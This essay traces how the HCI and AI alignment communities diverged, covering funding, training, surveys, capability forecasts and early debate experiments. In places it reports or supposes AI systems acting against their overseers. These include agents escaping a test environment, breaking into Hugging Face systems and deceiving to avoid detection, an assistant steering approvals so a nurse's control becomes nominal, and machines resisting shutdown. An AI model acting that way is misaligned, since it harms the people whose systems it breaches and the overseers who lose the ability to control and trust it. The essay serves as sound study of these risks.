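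AI risk research depended much more on philanthropy. Transformer reports that federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, so most organisations turn to donors, very often ones with ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, and it made AI risk one of its priorities early on. The movement's largest AI funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder.

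| Funding | Total | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|
| A typical NSF computing project | At most $1 million over four years | $150,000–250,000 |
| Research grants from Stanford's institute, 2019–2024 | Over $40 million | $8 million |
| Open Philanthropy's first grant to Russell's centre, 2016 | $5.6 million over five years | $1.1 million |
| The renewal of that grant, 2021 | $12 million over five years | $2.4 million |
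| Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety, 2025 | $351 million | $351 million |

The last figure comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and covers technical safety, security and field-building. The total was $168 million in 2024, and the funder expects it to pass $1 billion in 2026, having committed $352 million in August alone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum that relies partly on guesses, implies that Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the 2025 funding the digest lists. That share should fall to a little over half in 2026, as the OpenAI Foundation and others give more. Because so much of the money comes from one donor, that donor's view of what the field is for matters a great deal.

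When Open Philanthropy funded Russell's centre, it said it wanted to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and build careers in it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre would secure the subject's place within machine learning and AI. It didn't mention HCI, and although it wasn't trying to keep HCI out, a young researcher could see from such grants which department to join.

The areas these funders covered did overlap. Russell had also applied to the NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, and Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the answer. Companies paid for both kinds of work. Google and Microsoft employees wrote the design guidelines, and OpenAI and DeepMind employed alignment researchers.

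### How people entered

HCI drew people from many departments. An older NSF description of its human-centered computing programme mentions scholars from the behavioural and social sciences, design, the digital humanities and computer science. HCI researchers usually learned to run studies with people during a doctorate, under a supervisor who had trained the same way.

People usually entered AI risk research by a different route. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary but typical computer science student. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on online forums about AI and humanity's future, and decides to work on AI risk. She then takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time.

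Ahmed and colleagues argue that people working on AI safety belong to a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four activities that hold it together: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Each supports the others. For example, someone who reads the forecasts on a forum may change careers because of them, then write papers for readers who already accept them. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund sped this up by paying for many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund collapsed along with his exchange, FTX, but the community carried on.

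This is a convincing account of how the community recruits and persuades people, but it doesn't show that the community's beliefs are wrong. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they can't say whether this one is unusually closed. HCI has its own conferences, favourite methods and supervisors who train their successors, and a sociologist could probably describe it in similar terms.

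The most direct reply from within the community was three comments on a LessWrong post of the paper's abstract and introduction. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't identify its main point, the person who had posted it explained that somebody else had written the paper, and the third comment was about formatting. People quoted by Transformer offer a better defence. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been hiring for a new team, says it is much easier to take on someone he knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, says university computer science isn't set up to support the cost of training the most advanced models. Both are good reasons for a small group to work the way it does, but Altair's also helps explain why outsiders don't get in.

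Training programmes have since given more people a way into the field. Applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. According to the title of a report listed in LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, the share of participants in a 2022 alignment course who worked on AI safety rose from 5% before the course to 37% after, although people who choose such a course are already interested in the subject. Experienced professionals have found the field harder to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and technology, who called the move the most complicated career change they had ever made.

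### What counted as evidence

Bo and colleagues asked researchers in AI safety and ethics whether studies of people count as useful evidence. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which both groups attend. Among those surveyed, 32 called their work mainly technical and 26 sociotechnical, meaning that they study AI together with the people and institutions around it. Another 25 worked on governance and ten on philosophical questions.

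Participants read about four risks, including the erosion of people's skills, biased decisions and human extinction. For each, they rated how useful it would be to study people (for instance, by testing a remedy with users) and to do something else (such as building an automated test). Bo and colleagues subtracted the second rating from the first and estimated how the difference varied with the risk and the researcher's discipline. Adding up their estimates gives these predictions, where a positive number means a preference for studying people.

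| Kind of risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and already here | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Serious but in the future, such as extinction | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Less serious and already here | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Less serious and in the future | 0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers value research with people, especially for serious present harms. For extinction risk, they have almost no preference either way, which is reasonable because nobody can recruit participants for a disaster that hasn't happened. But sociotechnical researchers rating the same risk still lean towards research with people.

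Every group wanted to do more human research than it was doing. Participants rated how much each barrier had held them back, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect). Lack of time had the highest average, 2.6. The table lists some of the other barriers.

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
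| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Unsure which methods to use | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Would rather use existing data | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Ethics rules | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The disciplines differed significantly on only three of these obstacles: methods, existing data and ethics rules. Shortages of time and money affected everyone about equally, so they help explain why the field does so little human research but not why technical researchers do less of it. The better explanation is that many technical researchers never learned how to do it. They also collaborated across disciplines less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did.

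Researchers described large practical obstacles in the interviews. One had planned a roughly $300,000 neuroscience study of people using AI, but dropped it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. A third, whose supervisor cared only about better test scores and building human-level AI, was trying to "shoehorn in" other interests while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with people because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

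Some of the doubts about human research were sound. Interviewees complained of badly controlled experiments and vague measures of trust, and pointed out that companies update models faster than anyone can retest them with people. Other doubts reflected unfamiliarity with this kind of research. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers, while a sociotechnical researcher said that asking ten people careful questions can teach you a lot. Technical interviewees also criticized standard practice, and one called the field's obsession with a single score from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary".

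Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to a study to make it look well grounded. This is a danger if conferences start to demand human studies from people who have never run one. Their sample is biased, because people who attend a conference on safe *and* ethical AI are probably more open to other disciplines than those who stay away. The true gap between technical and sociotechnical researchers may therefore be wider than the sample suggests.

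### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured separation by looking at who writes papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics, and had a language model discard matches that were about something else. This left 6,442 papers. They then classified researchers by the mix of terms in their papers and mapped collaborations among the 4,564 who had written at least two.

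By this count, 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp, significantly more than chance would produce. The separation is therefore real, but it is less complete than it sounds, because just over half of the 4,564 researchers had used terms from both lists and so counted as mixed.

The study's other prominent finding is weaker. According to the summary, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but the detailed results concern researchers, not papers. The 5% of researchers with the most collaborators lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few very well-connected people hold most research networks together, and this one would depend on them even if the two camps didn't exist. Researchers in different camps were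 also not always further apart than researchers in the same camp. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, but only 15% of pairs within ethics.

The study compares safety with ethics and leaves out CHI and CSCW, so it is only indirect evidence about HCI. It shows that researchers with overlapping concerns can publish at the same conferences for years and still collaborate mostly within their own group. HCI and AI risk researchers seldom shared conferences, so they probably collaborated less than safety and ethics researchers did, though nobody has counted their collaborations.

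Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what researchers wrote rather than whom they wrote with. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it discusses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines both fields' concerns). Splitting each scale into high (3 and above) and low gives four forms of engagement. The hospital examples are invented.

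| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High engagement | **Radical confrontation** (32 papers). Worry about the assistant escaping control is a distraction from the patients it already treats unfairly | **Critical bridging** (59 papers). Whose preferences should the assistant learn, and how can anyone check that it has learned them? |
| Low engagement | **Disengagement** (95.4% of papers). A new way to stop the assistant gaming its waiting-time target, with no mention of fairness | **Compartmentalized coexistence** (72 papers). Unfair rosters and loss of control both matter, and each gets its own part of the paper |

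Only 1.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, though that was more than four times the share among safety papers. The public quarrel between the fields therefore rarely appears in their research papers, most of which don't discuss the other side.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. Most papers in any field are about one narrow problem, and someone who writes about faulty sensors has little reason to discuss discrimination. The scoring was also difficult. Agreement was only moderate at first, and improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements. The 95.4% is best read as a measure of how seldom the subject comes up.

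Their results on content are more useful. About a third of the papers that engaged closely with the other field, whether to criticize it or build on it, dealt with moral reasoning or how machines learn what people want, compared with about a tenth of disengaged papers. None of the 91 closely engaged papers was about making models robust to attack, but a fifth of the disengaged papers were. Almost no safety papers involved affected people in design, a practice also used in HCI. When safety researchers studied how people and AI interact, they often treated the person as one of several agents in a system.

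### Did institutions cause the distance?

Because the themes of AI safety and AI ethics overlap so much, Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the two fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. Co-authorship records can't establish this, because people who ask different questions would also write papers with different colleagues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name funding as a possible cause of the conflict but leave it to others to investigate.

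For HCI and AI risk research, the order of events suggests that the different questions came before the separate venues and funding. By about 2003, Yudkowsky was asking how to give human values to a machine far cleverer than people. No such machine existed, so HCI researchers had no users to observe, and a reviewer at CHI would have had little basis for judging the answers. Forums then formed around this question, which universities didn't want to study. Large grants came later still. The Singularity Institute was 16 years old when Open Philanthropy first funded Russell's centre.

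Different research questions don't fully explain the difference in methods. Bo and colleagues estimate that the preference for studying people is 0.33 points lower when a risk lies in the future rather than the present, and 0.32 points lower among technical researchers than sociotechnical ones. In this sample, what researchers study and how they trained therefore seem to matter about equally. The comparison is rough because people also choose their training to suit the questions that interest them.

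A field's boundaries are also partly a matter of choice. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI is AI safety research. By that standard, someone who redesigns the hospital's screen so that nurses notice a double-booked anaesthetist is an AI safety researcher. They argue that this view conflicts with how safety researchers and their organisations talk about the field. A narrower definition gave a small community a clear purpose, but it also signalled to HCI researchers that the subject wasn't theirs.

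The two communities probably stayed apart at first because they asked different questions, and later, once those questions had begun to overlap, because their institutions were separate. RLHF, for example, was well within the expertise of HCI researchers, who had spent decades learning how the way a question is asked affects people's answers. But Christiano and colleagues presented their 2017 work at NeurIPS, and apart from a handful of workshops, the two communities had no shared conference, funder or supervisor through which an alignment researcher could find help from HCI researchers.

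## Why they disagreed: expectations of future AI capability

The two communities also expected different levels of capability from future AI. Russell's term "human-compatible" and the term "human-centered" both describe AI that serves people, but they lead to different designs. Much of the difference depends on whether one expects AI to surpass people at most tasks soon.

### Two designs for the hospital's assistant

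A designer who followed Shneiderman would start with the charge nurse, who would see the month's roster on one screen, ask the assistant to fill the gaps, preview its changes, move shifts herself and undo changes she didn't want. Russell's approach would start with the assistant's objective. The assistant would begin with an uncertain estimate of how the staff weigh overtime against waiting times, update it from the changes they accept and reject, and ask them when the answer matters. It would let them stop it, because an attempt to stop it is evidence that its estimate is wrong.

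| | Human-centered | Human-compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Nurses lose their skills and authority, and nobody answers for a bad roster | The assistant pursues the wrong objective and nobody can stop it |
| What to build | A powerful tool with visible choices, an undo button and a log | A machine that treats its own idea of what people want as possibly wrong |
| Who holds control | The nurse, with managers, auditors and regulators behind her | People, for as long as the assistant has a reason to defer to them |
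| How to tell whether it works | Watch nurses use it | Prove how it would behave, or test it in situations unlike its training |

The two assistants might look alike to the nurse for years, because both would propose changes and wait for her answer. With ordinary roster software, a screen where she can accept or reject changes is enough to keep her in charge. The software has no plans that her refusal could disrupt, so making it uncertain about her preferences would save her some clicks but wouldn't make anyone much safer.

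Now suppose the assistant can read email, run code and spend money, and plans better than anyone on the staff. It could learn which changes she approves without reading and word its proposals accordingly. Her buttons would still work, but only because the assistant had found no reason to bypass them. Her control would then depend on what the assistant is trying to achieve, which the design of her screen can't determine. A hospital could combine the two designs, but a designer who never expects such an assistant has little reason to add Russell's.

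### Shneiderman and Landay on the limits of machines

In his 2021 article for Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman urged readers not to believe that a machine acting by itself could replace or surpass people in "any meaningful notion of human intelligence, creativity, and responsibility".

Shneiderman blamed the idea on a rationalist habit of mind, which he traced to Aristotle and thought dominant in AI. In his account, rationalists trust algorithms and data, while empiricists, whose model is Leonardo da Vinci watching birds fly, expect the world to surprise them. He gave examples of systems that failed in conditions they weren't prepared for. Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, predicted outbreaks from people's searches for things like tissues. It worked until people searched differently and Google changed its search algorithms, and the company eventually shut it down. A self-driving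 Tesla drove into a white truck that it had failed to distinguish from the sky. Shneiderman concluded that machine learning repeats the past and that machines lack the curiosity and common sense to cope with anything new.

These examples are good evidence about the systems of the 2010s but weak evidence about what machines can never do. Alignment researchers study the same kind of failure, which they call distributional shift, and worry about it more as systems become more capable.

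Shneiderman's sentence also combines a forecast about whether machines can exceed human intelligence with a claim about whether they can take responsibility for a patient's death. The second is a question of law and morality, and a more intelligent machine wouldn't change the answer. He had a practical motive as well. He thought that designers who start from machine autonomy build dangerous products, and he cited stock market crashes and autonomous missile failures. Designers could follow his advice on design without sharing his forecast.

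James Landay, the HCI researcher who co-founded Stanford's institute, has also played down superintelligence, though the bluntest statement of his view comes from a reporter. In an Economic Times interview, which Telecom Live republished as *Real AI threats are disinformation, bias, and lack of transparency*, the reporter wrote that Landay "is not worried" about superhuman or artificial general intelligence (AGI). As the headline suggests, he was concerned about harms that people already suffer.

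Landay gave his own view in December 2025, when the institute asked its faculty for predictions about 2026. "There will be no AGI [artificial general intelligence] this year," he told Lynch (2025), in *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026*. He also expected "asymptoting", or levelling off, because developers were running out of good data and some smaller models had beaten huge ones. His forecast covers one year and one method, and is much more modest than Shneiderman's claim.

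### Russell on why control of a tool would fail

In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether humans could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are. He compares humans in that world to gorillas, whose ancestors accidentally gave rise to the line that led to human beings and whose survival now depends on what people decide.

People control a tool partly because they understand it better than it understands them. Russell thinks a more intelligent machine would reverse that. It could foresee an attempt to switch it off, and almost any goal would give it a reason to prevent this because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He agrees with the suggestion that people and machines should work in teams, but points out that a team fails if its members have different objectives, so the designers still have to solve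 the alignment problem.

Russell uses a story from physics to answer people who are sure that such machines are impossible. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, gave a speech dismissing the hope of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The story is a warning against confident denials, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is near, because plenty of other predicted breakthroughs never came. The gorilla comparison is also incomplete, because gorillas did not design people, test them or choose their objectives, whereas engineers do all three with AI. Russell's own proposal relies on that advantage. His argument is most convincing as the conditional claim that if machines come to plan much better than people, a good interface will not be enough.

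Some critics still reject the condition. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that "we have no idea how to create such machines" and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He regards the hope that models will improve themselves as a version of an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more moderate position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but object to treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They expect change to come only as fast as organisations adopt technology, and they expect people to keep control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. Neither is an HCI researcher, but their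 essay is probably the best current defence of the expectations that human-centered AI relies on.

### What the measurements of late 2026 show

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours has a time horizon of two hours. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach 160 hours, a working month, in a little over nine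 months.

A model still fails half the tasks at the limit of its time horizon, which is too unreliable for a hospital to let it run the operating rooms. But on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. AI has already exceeded people on that kind of work, which Shneiderman told his readers not to expect.

Models do less well on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may be temporary.

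The gap has a good technical explanation. Developers train models by trial and error, which works best when a computer can check each answer immediately. A computer can quickly test a program, but it may take years to judge whether a new research direction was wise. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

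Some parts of a hospital roster are easier to check than others. A computer can immediately check whether every shift has an anaesthetist, but it can't so easily check whether a nurse who has just lost a parent should work nights, or whether the staff will think the roster is fair. An AI assistant could become better than every human scheduler at the easily checked parts long before anyone knew how good it was at the rest.

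The most direct evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development comes from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. This evidence is relevant to Newport's view that self-improvement is a slogan that lets companies avoid explaining how they would build a superintelligence.

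Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A doubling of speed also doesn't rule out later obstacles, though METR saw no sign of them.

These results count against Landay's forecast that AI progress would level off. They count less against Narayanan and Kapoor, who distinguish what AI can do from what organisations do with it. At a Stanford HAI conference in November, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said he had never seen "such a gap between the capabilities and what's actually on the ground", according to the institute's *AI’s Future Is Still a Choice*. A hospital that adopts AI slowly would have more time to adapt. But an AI company that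 uses its own models to build better ones doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt them.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Human-centered designers keep people in charge partly because they expect a person with a good tool to do better than either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

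The average hides a difference that bears on the whole dispute. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. Two of the tasks show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
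| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine when they shouldn't. If so, more tasks will move from the first row of the table to the second as AI improves.

Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better partner alone at making decisions, but slightly better on average at creating things such as text or images. Only about a tenth of the results concerned creation, though. The experiments came from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most predate chatbots. In many, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided, which is a poor test of what a well-designed division of work could achieve.

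Later medical studies found the same difficulty with language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for the doctors with the model and 74% for the others. The model alone, with a prompt the researchers had written, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

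In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public short medical scenarios. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in under 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users left out important details and often failed to pick out the right answer from the model's replies.

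Both communities can use these results. An alignment researcher can point out that a person's approval is a weak safeguard because it adds little once the AI is better at the job. An HCI researcher can reply that in the second study the model had the answer but it was lost in the exchange with the user, which is the kind of problem HCI exists to solve. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but more knowledge alone would not have closed the gap of 60 percentage points.

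Another reason besides accuracy to keep a person in charge is that they may catch a system doing something it shouldn't. But the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that such behavior is getting harder to catch in the most advanced models.

### Who has moved, and who combines both views

Jakob Nielsen, whose rules for designing interfaces are among the best known in HCI, now expects superintelligence around 2030. He used to think people would keep three roles: deciding what to do, judging the results and persuading other people. In June 2026 he dropped judging the results from that list, because he expects AI to have better judgement than people within a few years (Nielsen, 2026, *UX Roundup*).

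Nielsen isn't afraid of losing control of superintelligent AI, though he admits that people won't be able to outsmart it as a lion tamer outsmarts a stronger animal. He argues that evolution gave people and lions the drive to dominate, survive and reproduce, but engineers designed AI without it, so AI "will do what it is told".

Nielsen therefore accepts Russell's forecast but rejects his fear, so the two sides disagree about whether a very capable machine would work against people, as well as about capability itself. Nielsen's argument counters the science-fiction worry that machines will want power for its own sake, but not Omohundro's worry about the off switch, which doesn't depend on machines having a survival instinct.

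An incident discussed at Stanford in September 2026 makes Nielsen's confidence harder to share. OpenAI's agents had got out of a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* reports that the agents coordinated, appeared aware that people might detect them, and took deceptive measures. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, said that hundreds of them had worked together over an extended period. The agents had no evolutionary history, and their deception served their task. The incident shows that a system can work around people without any inherited drive to do so, though it doesn't show that such agents would seek power in general.

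The discussion is a sign of change because Stanford's institute organised it, and the institute's founding beliefs of 2019 included nothing about systems that escape their operators. Rob Reich, a political scientist and one of the institute's associate directors, said that the apparent deception and the lack of a mature science of how such models behave gave "genuine cause for concern".

Landay has changed his view of how fast AI is advancing. In May 2026 he became director of an institute enlarged by a merger with Stanford's data science initiative. He said in Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI's next era* (2026) that the institute's founders had not known in 2019 how fast AI would transform life, and that the time left to shape it had become "much, much shorter". He was talking about the public good, scientific discovery and education, and did not mention loss of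 control, so his remarks don't show that he now shares Russell's view.

Meredith Ringel Morris, an HCI researcher at Google DeepMind, has done the most to bring general AI into her field's vocabulary. With Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, and other colleagues, she published *Levels of AGI* in 2023. It grades AI by how its performance compares with that of skilled adults and by how wide a range of tasks it covers:

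| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The paper has a separate scale for autonomy, with levels for tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and independent agent. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers choose how much to grant. Shneiderman similarly put automation and human control on separate axes, though he did not expect machines to reach the top of Morris's first scale.

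Morris's framework lets the two communities discuss the same system. It links each level of autonomy to its own risks, such as people losing skills when AI is a tool and misalignment when it is an agent. Its weak point is that it relies on people being able to choose how much autonomy to give AI. A hospital can decide to use a superhuman planner only as a consultant, but that decision will hold only if the planner's advice doesn't steer the staff and competitors don't force the hospital to delegate more. In *HCI for AGI* (2025), Morris asks HCI researchers to help with such problems instead of leaving them to people who build models.

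Microsoft has tried to combine both traditions in a product strategy. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that surpass people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, but remain within set limits and always serve people. He rejected pursuing an unbounded, highly autonomous machine, and acknowledged that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that a system designed to keep getting smarter stays safe.

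Limiting a system to one field is a more cautious plan than building a general agent, because it would reduce what the system could do and therefore the harm it could cause. But Suleyman has described this goal without yet explaining how to reach it. Diagnosing patients better than any doctor may require general abilities that would also help the system get around its limits.

### How often do HCI papers mention AI pursuing its own goals?

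A July 2026 study appears to show that HCI researchers take this risk seriously. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared reports from AI committees in 18 US states with "HCI literature". They found that 48% of the literature, but none of the state reports, mentioned AI pursuing its own goals or coming into conflict with human goals or values.

The 48% comes from the AI Risk Repository, not from a sample of HCI papers. The repository catalogues more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents, so the figure represents about 31 documents. Its compilers chose documents that list and classify AI risks. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that HCI is not the repository's home discipline, but they defend using it, arguing that it includes work on ethics, fairness and governance that addresses overlapping questions.

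These lists of AI risks are a reasonable basis for saying that the state committees overlooked a risk that specialists discuss, but they can't show how often HCI researchers discuss it. Only about half of the lists mention machines with their own goals, and the share among ordinary HCI papers is almost certainly much lower, since a study of how nurses use a scheduling screen is far less likely to mention them than a list of AI risks is. The risk was also missing from the themes that Tahaei and colleagues found in their review, though they didn't search for it. Nobody has yet counted how often it appears in a representative sample of CHI papers.

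### What does not depend on capability

Better forecasts of AI capability would settle only some of the dispute. In the hospital case, several questions have the same answer whether AI remains a limited tool or becomes better than people at most tasks.

| Question | If AI remains a limited tool | If AI exceeds people at most tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Can the nurse check each change herself? | Yes, if she has time | Often not, because she can't judge the reasons |
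| Could the assistant resist being switched off? | No | Possibly, depending on its objective |
| Should it follow the manager, the nurses or the patients? | People have to decide | People have to decide |
| Who answers to a patient whose operation it wrongly cancels? | The hospital and its supplier | The hospital and its supplier |
| Will anyone notice that patients who can't leave work get the worst appointments? | Only if someone looks | Only if someone looks, or tells the AI to |

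Greater capability can make the last three questions more urgent. An assistant that sets one ward's roster imposes somebody's values on 30 nurses, while one that runs a national health service imposes them on millions of people. But we can't tell from a forecast of superintelligence whose values those should be. Russell, whose basic game has one human in it, accepts this.

Some harms also arise from how people use a system, regardless of its capabilities. In McKinsey's *The case for human-centered AI*, Landay gives the example of computer vision systems that failed to recognise Black women. The fault wasn't very hard to fix, but the companies found it only after releasing the systems and facing public criticism. Better engineering alone would not have helped, because nobody on the original teams had thought to check. Landay recommends putting social scientists and ethicists on those teams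 from the start, because a separate safety group that sees the product just before release rarely has the standing to stop it.

Yang made a related argument to Lynch in 2025, before the Hugging Face incident. She wanted people's long-term development and well-being built into AI from the beginning, "not treated as a post-hoc alignment problem". Many alignment researchers would agree about starting early. They would add that an assistant can help its users develop in every test and still have learned the wrong objective, a possibility that matters more as the assistant becomes more capable.

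## 2016–2023: Early attempts to bring the two together

Some alignment researchers realised early on that their methods depended on people, whom they knew little about. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI asked social scientists for help. They pointed out that if a machine learns what people want by asking them questions, even perfect machine learning won't help when the answers are bad. People have biases, lack knowledge and answer differently when a question is reworded.

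Their main example was debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. Suppose one copy of the hospital's assistant argues that moving Thursday's hip operations to Friday is safe, and the other replies that Friday's only anaesthetist is on leave. The manager can check this in one record, without having to find the problem herself.

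Debate trains AI systems to be honest only if the people judging it favor honest arguments. If a confident tone sways the judges, the systems will learn to sound confident. Irving and Askell thought debate would help good judges correct their errors but make bad judges' errors worse. They didn't know whether most people were good or bad judges, and they couldn't find out through machine learning experiments alone.

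In 2019 no AI system could hold such a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play all three parts. They took the idea from HCI, where researchers run "Wizard of Oz" studies in which a hidden person plays a machine that nobody has built yet. In the debate experiments, however, participants would know that people were standing in for the machines. The experiments required debaters who knew more than the judge, experimenters who knew the right answer, and a few facts that the judge could check. Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether training improved judges and whether groups judged better than individuals.

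They had already tried some informal debates. In one, about theoretical computer science, the layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest side. HCI researchers find problems like this by watching users, yet the paper's list of useful fields, which ranged from experimental psychology to law, did not include HCI.

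When OpenAI announced the paper *AI safety needs social scientists* in 2019, it said it would hire social scientists to work on AI safety full time. Several of its researchers had also helped organise a workshop at Stanford's centre for the behavioural sciences.

### What the debate experiments found

OpenAI ran human debates in the second half of 2019, mostly about physics puzzles. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts (it doesn't). In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a target of more than 90% correct judgements, with at most ten minutes per debate. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, or used vague words and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them.

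The team changed the rules so that each round narrowed the debate to one disputed claim. A debater could also question separate copies of the opponent. Two teammates can play the copies if they aren't allowed to confer. A lying debater then had to work out the details of the lie in advance or risk giving contradictory answers.

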